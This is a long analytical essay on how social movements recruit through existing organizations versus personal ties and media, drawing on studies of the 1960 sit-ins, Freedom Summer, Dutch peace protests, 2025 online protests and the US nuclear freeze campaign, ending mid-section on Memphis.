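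Morris traced the spread of the sit-ins after Greensboro to telephone calls and training sessions. Shuttlesworth called Baker at SCLC headquarters, and she called the people she knew at colleges to ask what they were going to do. In churches, organizers taught students how to behave at a lunch counter. Morris also noted that the protests came first, and in clusters, in the border and seaboard states, where milder repression had allowed denser networks to form. They reached the Deep South later, and only in cities with movement centers.

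The Greensboro protest fits this account badly. Biggs and Andrews, in *From Protest to Organization* (2010), find that the four students planned very little and that no movement organization took part. The campus was already excited when the four returned that evening, and hundreds of students had joined by Saturday, when a mass meeting of 1,600 voted to pause the protest for negotiations. Students turned to the president of the local NAACP branch only after the first sit-in. He contacted the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a Northern-based group with long experience of sit-ins, because he had recently read one of its pamphlets.

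The campus was also an existing organization, but bloc recruitment there happened without the leaders' consent. Students recruited one another through shared rooms, classes and meals, without first winning over the college president. Oliver notes that administrators and teachers at Black colleges often tried to stop the protests because they feared losing state money.

### Was the wave spontaneous?

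The sociologist Lewis Killian challenged Morris in 1984. He knew one of the cases firsthand, having co-written *The Tallahassee Bus Protest* (Smith and Killian, 1958), a field report on the boycott there, while teaching at Florida State University. Students started the Tallahassee boycott, and two days later adults stepped in with an umbrella organization copied from Montgomery's. Oliver thinks Morris is right to stress planning, but she agrees with Killian that this boycott began spontaneously. In her view, organization mattered because it let people respond quickly to unplanned events.

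Anthony Oberschall agreed with Killian, which was unexpected because Morris might have seemed to be confirming Oberschall's own theory. In his 1989 chapter on the 1960 sit-ins, Oberschall still treated prior organization as pivotal to collective action, but he wanted to explain why the same sort of protest can remain an isolated incident for years and then suddenly spread. According to Andrews and Biggs, he and Killian both held that students took up the sit-in because other students' actions inspired them, and that Morris had overestimated established leaders and underestimated their conflicts with the students.

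There is good evidence for those conflicts. The student leader in Charlotte, North Carolina, refused help from the NAACP and publicly rebuked a CORE field secretary, Gordon Carey. Carey later said that the supposed outside agitators had followed the students. Even in Nashville, when a minister in North Carolina telephoned Lawson on 10 February to urge him on, Lawson and a colleague tried to persuade the students to wait. Baker recalled that protesters in different states had not been in contact with one another, so it is unlikely that her calls coordinated the wave.

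Stories like these can support either side, because earlier researchers had looked only at cities where sit-ins took place. Andrews and Biggs compared all 334 Southern cities with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 Black residents. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them between 1 February and 14 April. For each day except Sundays, Andrews and Biggs estimated the chance that a city with no sit-ins so far would have its first. The estimates below are chances per 1,000 for a day late in the week, in the middle of the wave.

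| City | Chance of a first sit-in that day |
|---|---|
| Typical city, with an NAACP branch and 16 Black college students | 2.2 |
| The same city with an SCLC affiliate | 4.3 |
| With an NAACP college chapter | 4.8 |
| With a CORE chapter | 6.4 |
| With a recent first sit-in 10 miles away | 8.2 |
| With 425 Black college students instead of 16 | 19.7 |

The number of NAACP branch members made no detectable difference. That result fits Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's argument that mass-membership organizations tend to stifle protest. CORE chapters often had only a handful of members. The Tallahassee chapter had 18 dues-paying members, yet it carried out the city's first sit-in on the date a CORE field secretary had suggested by telephone. Andrews and Biggs conclude that a small cadre of committed activists mattered more than a large membership.

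The sit-ins seem to have spread between cities through the news. After a sit-in in one city, the chance of another roughly tripled over the next three days in cities where the first city's newspaper circulated, even 250 miles away. Andrews and Biggs also tested for the effect of personal networks, using college athletic leagues, whose teams travelled to one another's campuses, and found no clear effect. Athletic leagues are a crude measure of friendship, but they also searched interviews and contemporary reports and found no protester who had first heard of a sit-in from an acquaintance in another city. In Atlanta, Lonnie King read about Greensboro in a Black newspaper and took the article to his fellow student Julian Bond. Charlotte's student leader heard the news on his car radio.

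This is strong evidence against the idea that ministers' networks carried the sit-ins from city to city, but weaker evidence against the importance of the churches. The statistical model has no measure of congregations. Its nearest substitute is whether a city had an SCLC affiliate or board member, and only 34 cities did. The estimate for SCLC just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but its margin of error runs from no effect to nearly a fourfold increase, and Andrews and Biggs could not rule out that SCLC, CORE and the NAACP college chapters all had the same effect. The model also covers only each city's first sit-in, and they agree that movement organizations were vital for keeping campaigns going afterwards, when students needed bail, lawyers and training.

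The results also separate how news of the sit-ins spread between cities from how protesters were recruited within each city, which Morris and his critics had argued about together. A student in Raleigh could learn from a newspaper that students elsewhere were sitting in, but she still needed others to join her. Andrews and Biggs suggest that the news reached a few opinion leaders in each city, who then recruited others through personal ties. Bloc recruitment concerns that local step, and on this account existing groups remained important there, although they were mainly colleges.

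A survey of individual students is harder to reconcile with Morris. In *Who joined the sit-ins and why*, Biggs (2006) reanalysed a sample of 255 students at Southern Black colleges in 1962. Those who often went to church were less likely to have joined the sit-ins, though protest was more likely where there were activist ministers. Biggs says on his research page, *The Wave of Sit-In Protests in the American South, 1960*, that the results undermine the view that congregations were places where people mobilized. The sample is small and covers only students, so it is weak evidence about the middle-aged women who walked to work in Montgomery. Still, if churches had recruited students in blocs, regular churchgoers should have been overrepresented in the sit-ins.

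### The churches that stayed out

The Black church did not join the movement as a whole, according to an essay in Religion & Politics. For most of the twentieth century, Black critics complained that churches were failing in the struggle for racial progress. The movement of the late 1950s was a startling break with that record, but even then only "a small remnant" experienced it firsthand.

The share of churches that stayed out is hard to estimate, but the sit-ins give some idea. Four-fifths of the cities that Andrews and Biggs studied had no sit-in that spring, and almost all of them must have had Black churches. Even an activist minister was not always enough. Ten cities with SCLC affiliates had no sit-ins. In New Orleans, the Reverend A. L. Davis led the city's alliance of Black ministers and sat on SCLC's board, but students gave up the idea of protesting after Dillard University threatened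 to expel those who did.

Joseph H. Jackson led the largest Black denomination, the National Baptist Convention, from 1953 to 1982. He opposed civil disobedience, preferring legal and economic progress, and criticized the sit-ins. King and other ministers backed a rival, Gardner Taylor, who failed to unseat him in 1961. Many of Taylor's supporters then left to found the Progressive National Baptist Convention. Jemison, who had led the Baton Rouge boycott, stayed on as Jackson's general secretary and eventually succeeded him.

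Jackson could keep the convention's name and money out of the movement, but he could not stop King's congregation from joining, because Baptist churches govern themselves and choose their own ministers. This independence let the movement recruit churches one at a time, but it also meant that winning over the convention's president would not have brought in the Baptists as a single bloc.

### Were the churches necessary?

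Morris kept his thesis, but his emphasis shifted. In his 1999 review he repeated that the sit-ins spread quickly because the organizational structures were already in place, and that research on the movement had helped to discredit the idea of spontaneous protest. He did not discuss Killian's objections there. In 1981 he had told readers to abandon the assumption that the sit-ins were "a collegiate phenomenon", but in 1999 he wrote that their mass base at first "consisted largely of Black college students". He also credited television, radio and the Black press with helping to spread word of the Montgomery boycott.

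Activist churches do not appear to have been necessary for starting the sit-ins. Six cities had sit-ins without any movement organization, not even an SCLC affiliate, and the number of college students was the best predictor of protest. Activist ministers probably helped, and in Nashville they helped a great deal, but many other churches were present and played no active role.

The case for the churches is stronger for the bus boycotts than for the sit-ins, largely because a boycott needs far more people. Four students can hold a sit-in, but a boycott needs most of a city's riders, including people with jobs and children, to stay off the buses every day. No one has compared boycott cities with similar cities, as Andrews and Biggs did for the sit-ins, so the evidence can't prove that a long boycott was impossible without churches. Churches also can't fully explain when the boycotts happened.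 Black southerners boycotted segregated streetcars in most of the region's major cities between 1900 and 1906, and although they kept going to church, half a century passed before the Baton Rouge bus boycott.

Even so, it is hard to think of another institution in Montgomery that could have done the same job. The essay in Religion & Politics calls churches the only Black-controlled organizations with the potential for mass mobilization. If that is right, they were close to indispensable for a year-long boycott, partly because segregation had left Black residents so few other places to organize. In a city with strong unions, public halls and political parties open to everyone, organizers would have had more options and depended less on any one of them.

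## Does the pattern hold in other movements?

The women's movement in the United States is a useful test because American women in 1960 had no equivalent of the Black church. They had clubs, but the clubs did not want a feminist movement. In 1973, the political scientist Jo Freeman, who took part in the movement, published an influential account of how it started. Her *On the Origins of Social Movements* (1999) restates the argument and extends it to three other movements.

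Discontent alone does not produce a movement, she argues, since women had as much to complain of in 1955 as in 1965. People also need a network through which they already communicate, and it has to be "co-optable", meaning that its members have had experiences that make them receptive to the new idea and that no rule or ideology stands in their way. If the network is well formed, a crisis is enough to start a movement, but if it is rudimentary, somebody has to do a great deal of organizing.

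The network that produced the National Organization for Women (NOW) was a by-product of government. In 1961 President Kennedy set up a commission on the status of women, and some fifty state commissions followed. Their members documented discrimination and met every year. At the 1966 conference, officials refused to allow a resolution asking the federal employment commission to take sex discrimination as seriously as race discrimination. A small group of women agreed over lunch to found NOW, and 28 people paid five dollars each to join that day. A separate, younger branch of the women's movement began in 1967 and 1968, when women from the student left formed groups in at least five cities without knowing of NOW.

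As late as 1966, the National Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs turned down suggestions that it become a women's version of the NAACP, because it was afraid of the word "feminist". It had looked like an ideal host for the women's movement, since it had 180,000 members and regularly lobbied for laws that would help women.

Freeman's idea of a co-optable network risks being circular. If the only sign that a network is co-optable is that a movement co-opted it, the theory can never be proved wrong and can't help an organizer choose whom to approach. Freeman admits it is hard to say exactly what makes a network co-optable. Still, an organizer could have learned of the federation's fear of feminism beforehand by asking its officers.

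Her evidence also falls short of showing bloc recruitment. The state commissions never joined NOW, but individual women who had met through them did, which shows that a network can help founders find one another. Her account of the welfare rights movement comes closer. George Wiley, a former chemistry professor, opened an office in Washington in May 1966 and linked scattered local groups of welfare recipients around the country. On 30 June, two thousand people joined forty marchers in Columbus, Ohio, another two thousand picketed in New York, and groups in fifteen other cities took part. The protests came together quickly, but many of the groups already existed to demand more money for the poor, so Wiley was mostly building a coalition.

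### Who went to Mississippi?

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson argued that whether a person joins a movement depends not only on her disposition but also on whether she meets members, likes them and has time to spare. Their evidence came mainly from people who had joined, so it cannot show whether people who stayed out had just as many friends in the movement.

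The sociologist Doug McAdam found a way to study some of the people who stayed out. In 1964, civil rights organizations invited students, most of them white Northerners, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching in temporary schools. Three workers were murdered at the start of the project, which was known as Freedom Summer. Applicants had filled in a five-page form, and *A Season to Remember* describes how McAdam found the original forms, already catalogued, in Atlanta.

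McAdam found 1,068 applications in the archive and compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew. This comparison is better than a survey of activists because everyone in it had volunteered and answered the application questions before the summer began. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants. Their position in these networks predicted participation better than ideological commitment, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison list on networks.

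According to a textbook chapter, *Micromobilization*, 90 percent of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or civic organization. Only 22 percent had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10 percent were married, and 2 percent had children. Having many friends in the movement and few family obligations apparently made people more likely to volunteer.

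McAdam's results support the importance of ties, but they don't show bloc recruitment, since a student who belonged to five clubs may have heard of the project from none of them. In a later analysis with Ronnelle Paulsen, McAdam found that past membership predicted participation only when the person had a strong activist identity that her social ties reinforced. At Berkeley, which had a strong tradition of liberal activism, students heard about Freedom Summer and encouraged one another to go without much help from organizations. Hanspeter Kriesi similarly found that in the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, local organizations recruited more of the participants where the counterculture was weak, and countercultural networks recruited more where the organizations were weak. So an existing organization may be most useful in a town where hardly anyone has protested before.

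### Churches after the civil rights movement

The US movement against the Reagan administration's policy in Central America resembles Montgomery much more closely. In the 1980s, several hundred congregations declared themselves sanctuaries for refugees from El Salvador and Guatemala whom the government refused to recognize. A congregation usually debated the question and voted on it, then found the refugees beds, jobs and lawyers, at some legal risk. The congregation committed itself as a body and supplied what a church already has, which is a building, volunteers and a habit of looking after people. *Micromobilization* cites research by Wiltfang and McAdam that found clergy were among those who gave the movement the most time.

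Christian Smith's *Resisting Reagan* (1996), the main study of the Central America peace movement, gives churches a central role. Missionaries and returning travellers told congregations what they had seen, and the congregations had ways to pass the news on. Elsewhere Smith writes that religious people and organizations contributed "indispensable resources" to movements from Gandhi's to Poland's Solidarity. But he lists only movements that took place. To show that the resources were indispensable, he would also need cases in which people had the same grievance but no churches. He would have to explain the many congregations that never discussed El Salvador before he could conclude that churches were sufficient.

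*Pulpits and Platforms* (Fitzgerald and Spohn, 2005) gives a better idea of how much churchgoing matters by itself. It used a 1993 national survey of 1,206 Black Americans, 40 percent of whom had been to a protest meeting, demonstration or neighbourhood march in the past year. After adjusting for age, income, education and other differences, Fitzgerald and Spohn found that people who went to church more often were less likely to have protested. Attending a church where people talked about politics raised the odds, for example where the clergy urged members to get involved or a political leader spoke at a service. Each point on their scale of political communication raised the odds of protest by 26 percent.

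A member who comes every Sunday to a church that never mentions politics has less free time and no more reason to protest. Active church members at first seemed more likely to protest, but that relationship disappeared once Fitzgerald and Spohn controlled for work in church outreach programmes and membership of organizations for improving the position of Black Americans. Belonging to such an organization multiplied the odds of protest by about 4.3. The church's political culture still mattered, but only for people with less education and few ties to secular organizations.

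This last result suggests that a church helps a movement most when it reaches people no other organization reaches. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so we can't rule out that people who liked protest chose political churches. It also covers ordinary protest in the early 1990s, when Black Americans had many more ways to take part in politics than in 1955.

### Where do sympathizers drop out?

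Klandermans and Oegema studied a Dutch peace demonstration against cruise missiles. Nearly three-quarters of their sample of 114 sympathized with it, but only 4 percent went. Most of the loss came between hearing an appeal and wanting to go. Going by Klandermans's later summary, roughly 84 people sympathized, 65 of them heard an appeal, 11 of those wanted to go, and 5 went.

So most of the loss was among people who agreed with the cause and already knew about the event. The bigger task was to make them want to go. *Micromobilization* reports that friends, relatives and neighbours did more to achieve this than formal contact from a peace organization. Sympathizers also had to believe that the demonstration might have some effect, though not necessarily that it would stop the missiles. A congregation can help at this stage if its members talk one another into going, but a notice on the board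 alone probably adds little.

Even petitions lose many of the people who intend to sign them. Oegema and Klandermans later followed people who intended to sign a Dutch petition against the missiles. Within a few months, 18.2 percent had changed their minds, and 14.8 percent of the rest never got round to signing, so about 70 percent of the original group signed. Weak commitment explained part of the loss, as did having few supporters around them or no contact with people who had signed.

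The 4 percent in the Dutch study was not a failure, however. About 550,000 people, close to 4 percent of the Dutch population, attended the demonstration in The Hague in October 1983, making it one of the largest protests in the country's history. A movement can fill a city centre without most of its sympathizers, but it needs most of them for a boycott or a strike, so a low share is a much greater problem for those forms of action.

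### Strangers and late believers

Some movements recruit people who know nobody in them. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1995) compared animal rights protesters with opponents of the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The anti-nuclear protesters had mostly come through existing political networks. Many of the animal rights protesters had joined after a "moral shock", Jasper and Poulsen's term for an event or piece of information so outrageous that a person wants to act even without friends in the movement. The typical example is a photograph of an animal in a laboratory, on a leaflet or at a street table.

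This is good evidence that prior ties are not necessary, but poor evidence about how well leaflets work, since a survey of protesters leaves out everyone who looked at the photograph and kept walking. It may also matter that the picture can be understood at a glance, because a cause that takes half an hour to explain is less suited to a table in the street.

Most people can also stay inactive after a shock. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 percent of the residents who shared its goals took part. When they asked the others why they hadn't, 26 percent did not know the group existed and 8 percent said nobody had invited them. Only 5 percent said they thought others could do the work. That answer is the closest to Olson's free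 riding, although people may be reluctant to give it. So for about a third of the non-participants, the first obstacle was that no one had reached them. Local clubs and churches could have helped reach these people, but would have been less help in recruiting the 9 percent who objected to joining any group.

The evidence from abortion activism is mixed. Kristin Luker found that most of the pro-choice activists she studied had joined because others recruited them, while pro-life activists were more likely to have sought out the movement themselves. This doesn't fit easily with a simple theory of hosts, because the pro-life side had the churches. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), Ziad Munson interviewed activists and non-activists in four US cities. Unlike Luker, he found that many pro-life activists had been undecided, or even pro-choice, when they first took part. They had met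 someone in the movement, often at a turning point such as a move or a new school, gone to an event, and formed firm beliefs afterwards.

The two studies need not contradict each other, because Luker studied an earlier period, when people angry about abortion had fewer groups ready to invite them. Munson's result is partly encouraging for bloc recruitment, since it implies that a movement can recruit members of a host who don't yet agree with it. Kathleen Blee's interviews with 34 women in US racist groups suggest the same. As *Micromobilization* summarizes them, only 8 had joined on their own initiative, while friends, acquaintances, husbands, boyfriends and other relatives had brought in the other 26. Many of the women described an ideological conversion, but for most of them it came after they had met people in the movement. Munson's study does undermine the idea that an organizer should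 look only for groups whose members already hold the right opinions.

### Two problems of inference

People who join organizations differ from people who don't, so they may protest more even if membership itself has no effect. Members of Bread for the World, an anti-hunger organization, were more likely than the general public to believe that people like them could influence the government. Membership may have given them this confidence, or they may have joined because they had it.

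McAdam's comparison reduces this problem because all his subjects had applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi. But the students who belonged to more organizations may still have been more determined. An ideal study would take a few hundred similar congregations, ask the leaders of a randomly chosen half to support a campaign, and count how many members of each congregation took part.

Another problem is that studies of successful movements leave out well-organized communities that never protested. Suppose a researcher visits 20 towns that held boycotts and finds strong churches in 18 of them. If 162 of the 180 towns without a boycott also had strong churches, the share is 90 percent in both groups, and strong churches don't explain where boycotts happened. The researcher can discover this only by also visiting the towns without boycotts, which is why the comparison of cities that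 had sit-ins with cities that didn't was so valuable.

Freeman includes some negative cases. Besides the businesswomen's federation, she mentions fraternities and athletic associations, which connected thousands of students but played little part in the student movement. These are brief examples rather than a sample, but they show that a dense network is not enough on its own.

### Who joins, and how fast does a movement grow?

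Most of this research is about how participants came to join. The claim that recruiting groups is *faster* needs different evidence, because a movement can draw most of its recruits through personal ties and still grow slowly. For example, one movement might gain 50 members a year, all through friends, while another gains 5,000, with 2,000 coming through friends and 3,000 through television. The second would be growing a hundred times as fast, even though personal ties account for only 40 percent of its recruits.

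Snow and colleagues linked a movement's growth to its members' outside networks. Members who keep their jobs, families and outside friends keep meeting new people to invite. Members who cut themselves off, as many Hare Krishna devotees did when they moved into a temple, soon have only strangers left to approach. Nichiren Shoshu, the Buddhist movement that Snow studied, kept its outside ties. It began in the United States in 1960, largely as a support group for Japanese women who had married American servicemen, and by 1974 it claimed some 200,000 members, most of them young and not Japanese. If that figure is roughly right, the movement grew rapidly through individual friendships, without any existing congregation joining as a group.

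Movements can also grow without strong ties, at least for some purposes. König argues that New Age grew rapidly through small businesses and casual acquaintances, and he cites other sociologists who thought the mass media created and sustained the occult milieu. His own evidence that New Age attracted isolated people is thin, as he acknowledges. It includes a workshop on relationship techniques where 27 of the 29 participants were single. New Agers could buy the same books without relying on one another, and König observes that they took hardly any collective action despite their numbers.

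NOW is perhaps the best example of growth through the media. It had over three hundred charter members by the end of October 1966, and its early members knew far more about publicity than about running an organization. Membership did not rise significantly until 1970, when the national press ran major stories on women's liberation all at once. Freeman blames the slow start on a shortage of organizers. A network helped the founders find each other, but newspapers seem to have brought in large numbers of members.

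The evidence that recruiting through existing groups is faster than recruiting individuals is much weaker than the evidence that ties help people to join. The first days in Montgomery and Wiley's summer of 1966 show that existing groups can move quickly, but not how quickly the same people would have moved if someone had approached them individually.

### Protest organized online

Movements can now grow much faster than they could through church meetings. In September 2025, anonymous young Moroccans calling themselves GenZ212 organized protests about hospitals and schools on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. Their server had well over 100,000 members within weeks, but joining a server takes a few seconds, and the crowds in the streets were far smaller. In the Dutch study's terms, the platform was very effective for informing people about a protest but much less effective for getting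 them to attend.

Protests organized online can still involve existing organizations. In Nepal, where protests brought down the government in the same month, young people also used Discord, but an existing charity, Hami Nepal, helped coordinate the protests. In the United States, the 50501 protests grew out of a Reddit post in January 2025. By the time of the much larger No Kings demonstrations that June and October, the organizers included the American Civil Liberties Union, labour unions and Indivisible, which has local groups across the country.

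Estimates of the size of these crowds can't show how people came to be in them. A nurse might see a No Kings post on Instagram, decide to go when a colleague asks her, and travel on a bus her union hired. A survey that asks only where she heard about the protest would attribute her attendance to social media. If it asked only who invited her, it would attribute her attendance to a colleague, and if it asked only how she got there, to the union. A useful survey has to ask all three questions because each answer gives only part of how she came to attend.

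Surveys of two earlier protests with a reputation for being organized online suggest that friends were still very important. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson (2012) analysed interviews with 1,050 participants in the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Nearly half had first heard of the protests face to face, compared with a little over a quarter through Facebook. The sample was not random, and the figures cover only how people first heard of the protests. In Spain, Eva Anduiza, Camilo Cristancho and José Sabucedo (2014) compared the *indignados* demonstration of May 2011, a protest against austerity and the political parties, with other Spanish demonstrations of the time. Its participants were more likely to have come through personal contacts and online social networks, and less likely to have come through fellow members of an organization, newspapers or television.

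The Spanish result is more damaging to Oberschall's argument. New groups with no formal membership called a large protest, and although friends still did much of the recruiting, established organizations did comparatively little.

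## How did the nuclear freeze campaign enlist existing organizations?

The founders of the nuclear freeze campaign meant from the start to work through established organizations, unlike the new groups that called the Spanish demonstration. Randall Forsberg, a US arms-control researcher, had been speaking to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed an achievable common goal. In December 1979 she proposed one at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an anti-nuclear organization. The main groups behind Mobilization were already urging the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well.

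Leaders of the peace groups asked Forsberg to write the idea down, and she drafted the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Her research institute published it in April 1980 with the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization; Clergy and Laity Concerned; and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, which had trained King in nonviolence a generation earlier. Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, also drew up a plan that ran to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace groups, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and only after that take the freeze into elections.

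This order roughly follows from Oberschall's argument about costs. The campaign is therefore a useful test of that argument for a cause in which no single community had its own grievance.

### The peace groups

Kemper argues in *More Than a FREEZE* that the peace networks already existed but had nothing to unite them. Uniting them was coalition-building rather than bloc recruitment. The campaign mainly gained resources at this stage. AFSC, for example, had paid organizers in several New England states, each with a mailing list and a committee of volunteers.

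According to a colleague's account for AFSC, its New England peace staff had a soul-searching discussion about whether to support the freeze, because it would not abolish any weapons. They eventually decided it was worth supporting as a first step. Frances Crowe, who worked in AFSC's western Massachusetts office, then joined Randy Kehler of the nearby Traprock Peace Center to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot.

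Kehler had come to the idea separately. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler, 1987*, he recalls hearing of it in the autumn of 1979 through Senator Mark Hatfield's proposed amendment to SALT II, the US-Soviet arms treaty then before the Senate. He started work in January 1980, three months before Forsberg's group published the "Call".

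His volunteers collected signatures at supermarkets and shopping centres, according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter in Bradford Martin's history of 1980s activism. They also held house meetings, showed films and spoke in schools. Voters in three state senate districts approved the freeze by 59 to 41 percent, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities that backed Ronald Reagan for president the same day, as Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

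The national leaders had been dismayed to see the freeze on a ballot so early, because their plan left elections until last. Bloc recruitment only partly explains the result. Existing organizations supplied the organizers, but much of the work was approaching shoppers and voters one at a time.

### Town meetings

At annual town meetings in New England, local voters debate and decide the town's business, usually matters such as buying a dump truck or mending the library roof. David McCauley, AFSC's organizer in Vermont, predicted to his colleagues that fifteen towns there would vote for the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. By AFSC's count, seventeen did so in 1981. That August, supporters walked for about three days from Washington to Moscow, two villages in Vermont. The walk got far more publicity than it otherwise would have because the federal government barred a Soviet embassy official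 from speaking at the end.

Sources disagree about how many Vermont towns voted for the freeze in March 1982. AFSC gives 177, while Wittner gives 159 out of 180. *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power*, an article in the local newspaper The Commons, reports that the question was on the agenda in 192 towns and failed in 32, which leaves 160. The two lower figures nearly agree, so about 160 seems safer.

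Arnie Alpert started as AFSC's organizer in neighbouring New Hampshire in August 1981. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987*, he says that many people in the state cared about disarmament, but he found no local peace groups that met regularly. AFSC had a mailing list of perhaps 1,500 people, and its autumn newsletter explained how to get the freeze onto a town's agenda, which required ten registered voters to sign a petition by the end of January. People around Peterborough who had taken part in the Vermont walk contacted others in neighbouring towns and formed the Monadnock Peace Coalition. By March, 70 or 80 New Hampshire towns had the freeze on their agendas.

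Alpert was using an existing meeting to create new groups, which is almost the reverse of bloc recruitment. To get ten signatures, a supporter had to talk to at least nine neighbours, and she learned who might help her with something else later. Many of these people already knew one another through churches or through opposition to the Seabrook nuclear power plant, and in some of the northern groups most members were over 60. The town supplied a hall, a date, an audience and a way of deciding, and the campaign did not have to win over a leader to get them.

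But the town itself committed little. In Cornwall, Vermont, voters considered the freeze between a new furnace for the firehouse and some land for a parking lot. Their yes vote only asked their representatives in Congress to press the president for a freeze. Such a vote is an endorsement, though a better one than a bishop's signature, because the people in the room made it themselves. Opponents could attend open meetings too. When two people heckled McCauley at a film showing in a New Hampshire church, he told them they had a lot in common and ought to get together. They then founded a group that brought in its own speakers and films. In 1983 the freeze lost in about half of the New Hampshire towns that voted on it.

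### Churches and bishops

Of the freeze campaign's host organizations, churches were the most like those in Morris's study. Several national church organizations had endorsed the freeze by November 1981, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Growing numbers support US nuclear disarmament*. By the following March, the National Council of Churches, which represented 40 million Protestants, also supported it. Time reported that at least 70 of the 368 US Catholic bishops had spoken out against the arms race or for a freeze. According to Wittner, every major US religious body except the fundamentalist denominations eventually supported the freeze.

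Wittner writes that activists took freeze resolutions to organizations they already belonged to. A Methodist who raises the freeze at her own church doesn't have to spend months earning the pastor's trust, and other members may already owe her a favour. Working through members should reduce the hours an organizer needs for each organization, perhaps by more than any better argument could. It also means that a movement's reach depends partly on which organizations its first supporters belong to.

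Southern Exposure, a magazine about the US South, reported in 1982 that local freeze groups in Tennessee had grown mostly out of religious and peace organizations. One was the Maryville chapter of Bread for the World, an anti-hunger organization. The chapter's president said it alternated its monthly meetings between hunger and peace. In terms of resources, this was a large commitment, because it took up half the meetings.

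Churches also lent rooms to the campaign. In September 1980, Forsberg led its first national organizing meeting in a church building across the street from the United Nations. Historians can easily overlook such help because it leaves no resolutions to count.

The Catholic bishops drew the most attention. In November 1982, 276 of them met in Washington to debate the second draft of a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, which condemned the arms race and called for public resistance to talk of winnable nuclear wars. They issued the final letter in 1983. One bishop, Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo, Texas, had already gone further by urging Catholics at a nearby nuclear-weapons assembly plant to consider other work. He set up a fund for those who left for moral reasons, though its $10,000 would not have supported many families for long.

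It is much less clear how many Catholics followed their bishops. White House aides feared that many would. An anonymous memo from December 1982, which Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, warned of deeper losses among Catholic voters in 1984 and suggested using abortion to divide the bishops' supporters. The Republicans had just lost seven percent of the Catholic vote in the midterm elections, but the country was in a deep recession, so the bishops may have had little to do with the loss. Some prominent Catholics opposed the letter, and a lay group held a conference against the freeze a month before the bishops met.

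Evangelicals supported a freeze by more than three to one, according to a Gallup poll that Maar cites, even though one of their best-known leaders campaigned against it. Jerry Falwell, the Baptist minister who led the conservative organization Moral Majority, bought full-page newspaper advertisements that mocked freeze supporters as "freezeniks". Falwell spoke for only some evangelicals, and the evangelist Billy Graham spoke in favour of the freeze. But if Falwell's opposition did so little to turn evangelicals against it, the bishops' support may not have turned Catholics towards it either. Both groups may just have shared the opinion of most other Americans.

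### Doctors, lawyers and unions

Physicians for Social Responsibility was nearly defunct when Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician working in Boston, became its president in 1979. She toured the country giving speeches about what nuclear war would do to the human body. By March 1982, *Time* reported, the organization had grown from ten doctors to 11,000, with 85 chapters in 45 states and a staff of 22. Its members gave public lectures on burns, blast and radiation sickness. The organization also distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about a nuclear explosion over San Francisco, and freeze groups showed it nationwide.

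This growth was very fast, but the doctors joined as individuals. No hospital or medical association enrolled its members as a group. The profession seems to have helped like-minded people find one another, much as the state commissions did for the founders of NOW. Other professions formed similar groups. About 350 professors from 42 colleges formed Chicago Area Faculty for a Freeze within about three months. In Boston, public-relations workers offered to produce brochures and write speeches for disarmament groups, which probably helped the cause more than their signatures would have.

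The older professional bodies mostly contributed endorsements. Wittner's list includes the American Nurses Association, the American Public Health Association, the National Education Association and the American Association of School Administrators. Many of the organizations that endorsed the freeze had never before taken a position on national defence. This made their endorsements valuable, although issuing one requires little work from a national office and none from ordinary members.

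Some organizers asked for less than support for the freeze. Alan Sherr, a Boston attorney, founded the Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control in 1981 and avoided endorsing any particular freeze proposal, while hoping for a statement of support from the American Bar Association. Ground Zero, an educational group founded by the former White House nuclear strategist Roger Molander, took no position on disarmament proposals. The National Council of Churches and the United Auto Workers endorsed its week of public meetings in April 1982, which reached 650 communities. An organization whose members disagree can more easily support a discussion than a specific demand. Ground Zero's work gave the freeze campaign an audience but no commitments of support.

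Unions were the last to join the campaign. Organized labour in the United States had been hawkish for much of the Cold War, and weapons factories employed union members. By Wittner's account, 25 national unions eventually backed the freeze, as did their federation, the AFL-CIO. The federation did so only in October 1983, almost a year after the campaign's greatest successes at the polls, so it is hard to credit the AFL-CIO with the earlier growth.

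The campaign had also given workers in the weapons industry little reason to join. The editor of a newsletter on converting weapons plants to civilian work estimated that a freeze in 1983 could put more than 300,000 jobs at risk. He thought early planning could prevent most of the hardship, but few freeze groups had done any. One group in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wanted to convert the local nuclear weapons plant but had not yet convinced the workers that it had other jobs for them.

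### How Memphis rewrote the petition

The freeze campaign in Memphis, Tennessee, began with students and teachers at Southwestern College who wanted the city to think more about disarmament. Pax Christi, a Catholic peace organization, and the Mid-South Peace and Justice Center soon joined them. This was a familiar kind of coalition, and it could easily have stayed mostly white and middle-class in a city that was about 40 percent Black.

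The Concerned Tenants of Public Housing had a different purpose, which was to save public housing from budget cuts and from sale to private developers. Pat Bryant, an organizer from a regional project on peace and human needs, encouraged them to work with the freeze group. One tenant, Catherine Howell, told Southern Exposure that they had children and other relatives who had already been to war, and that they were afraid of another.

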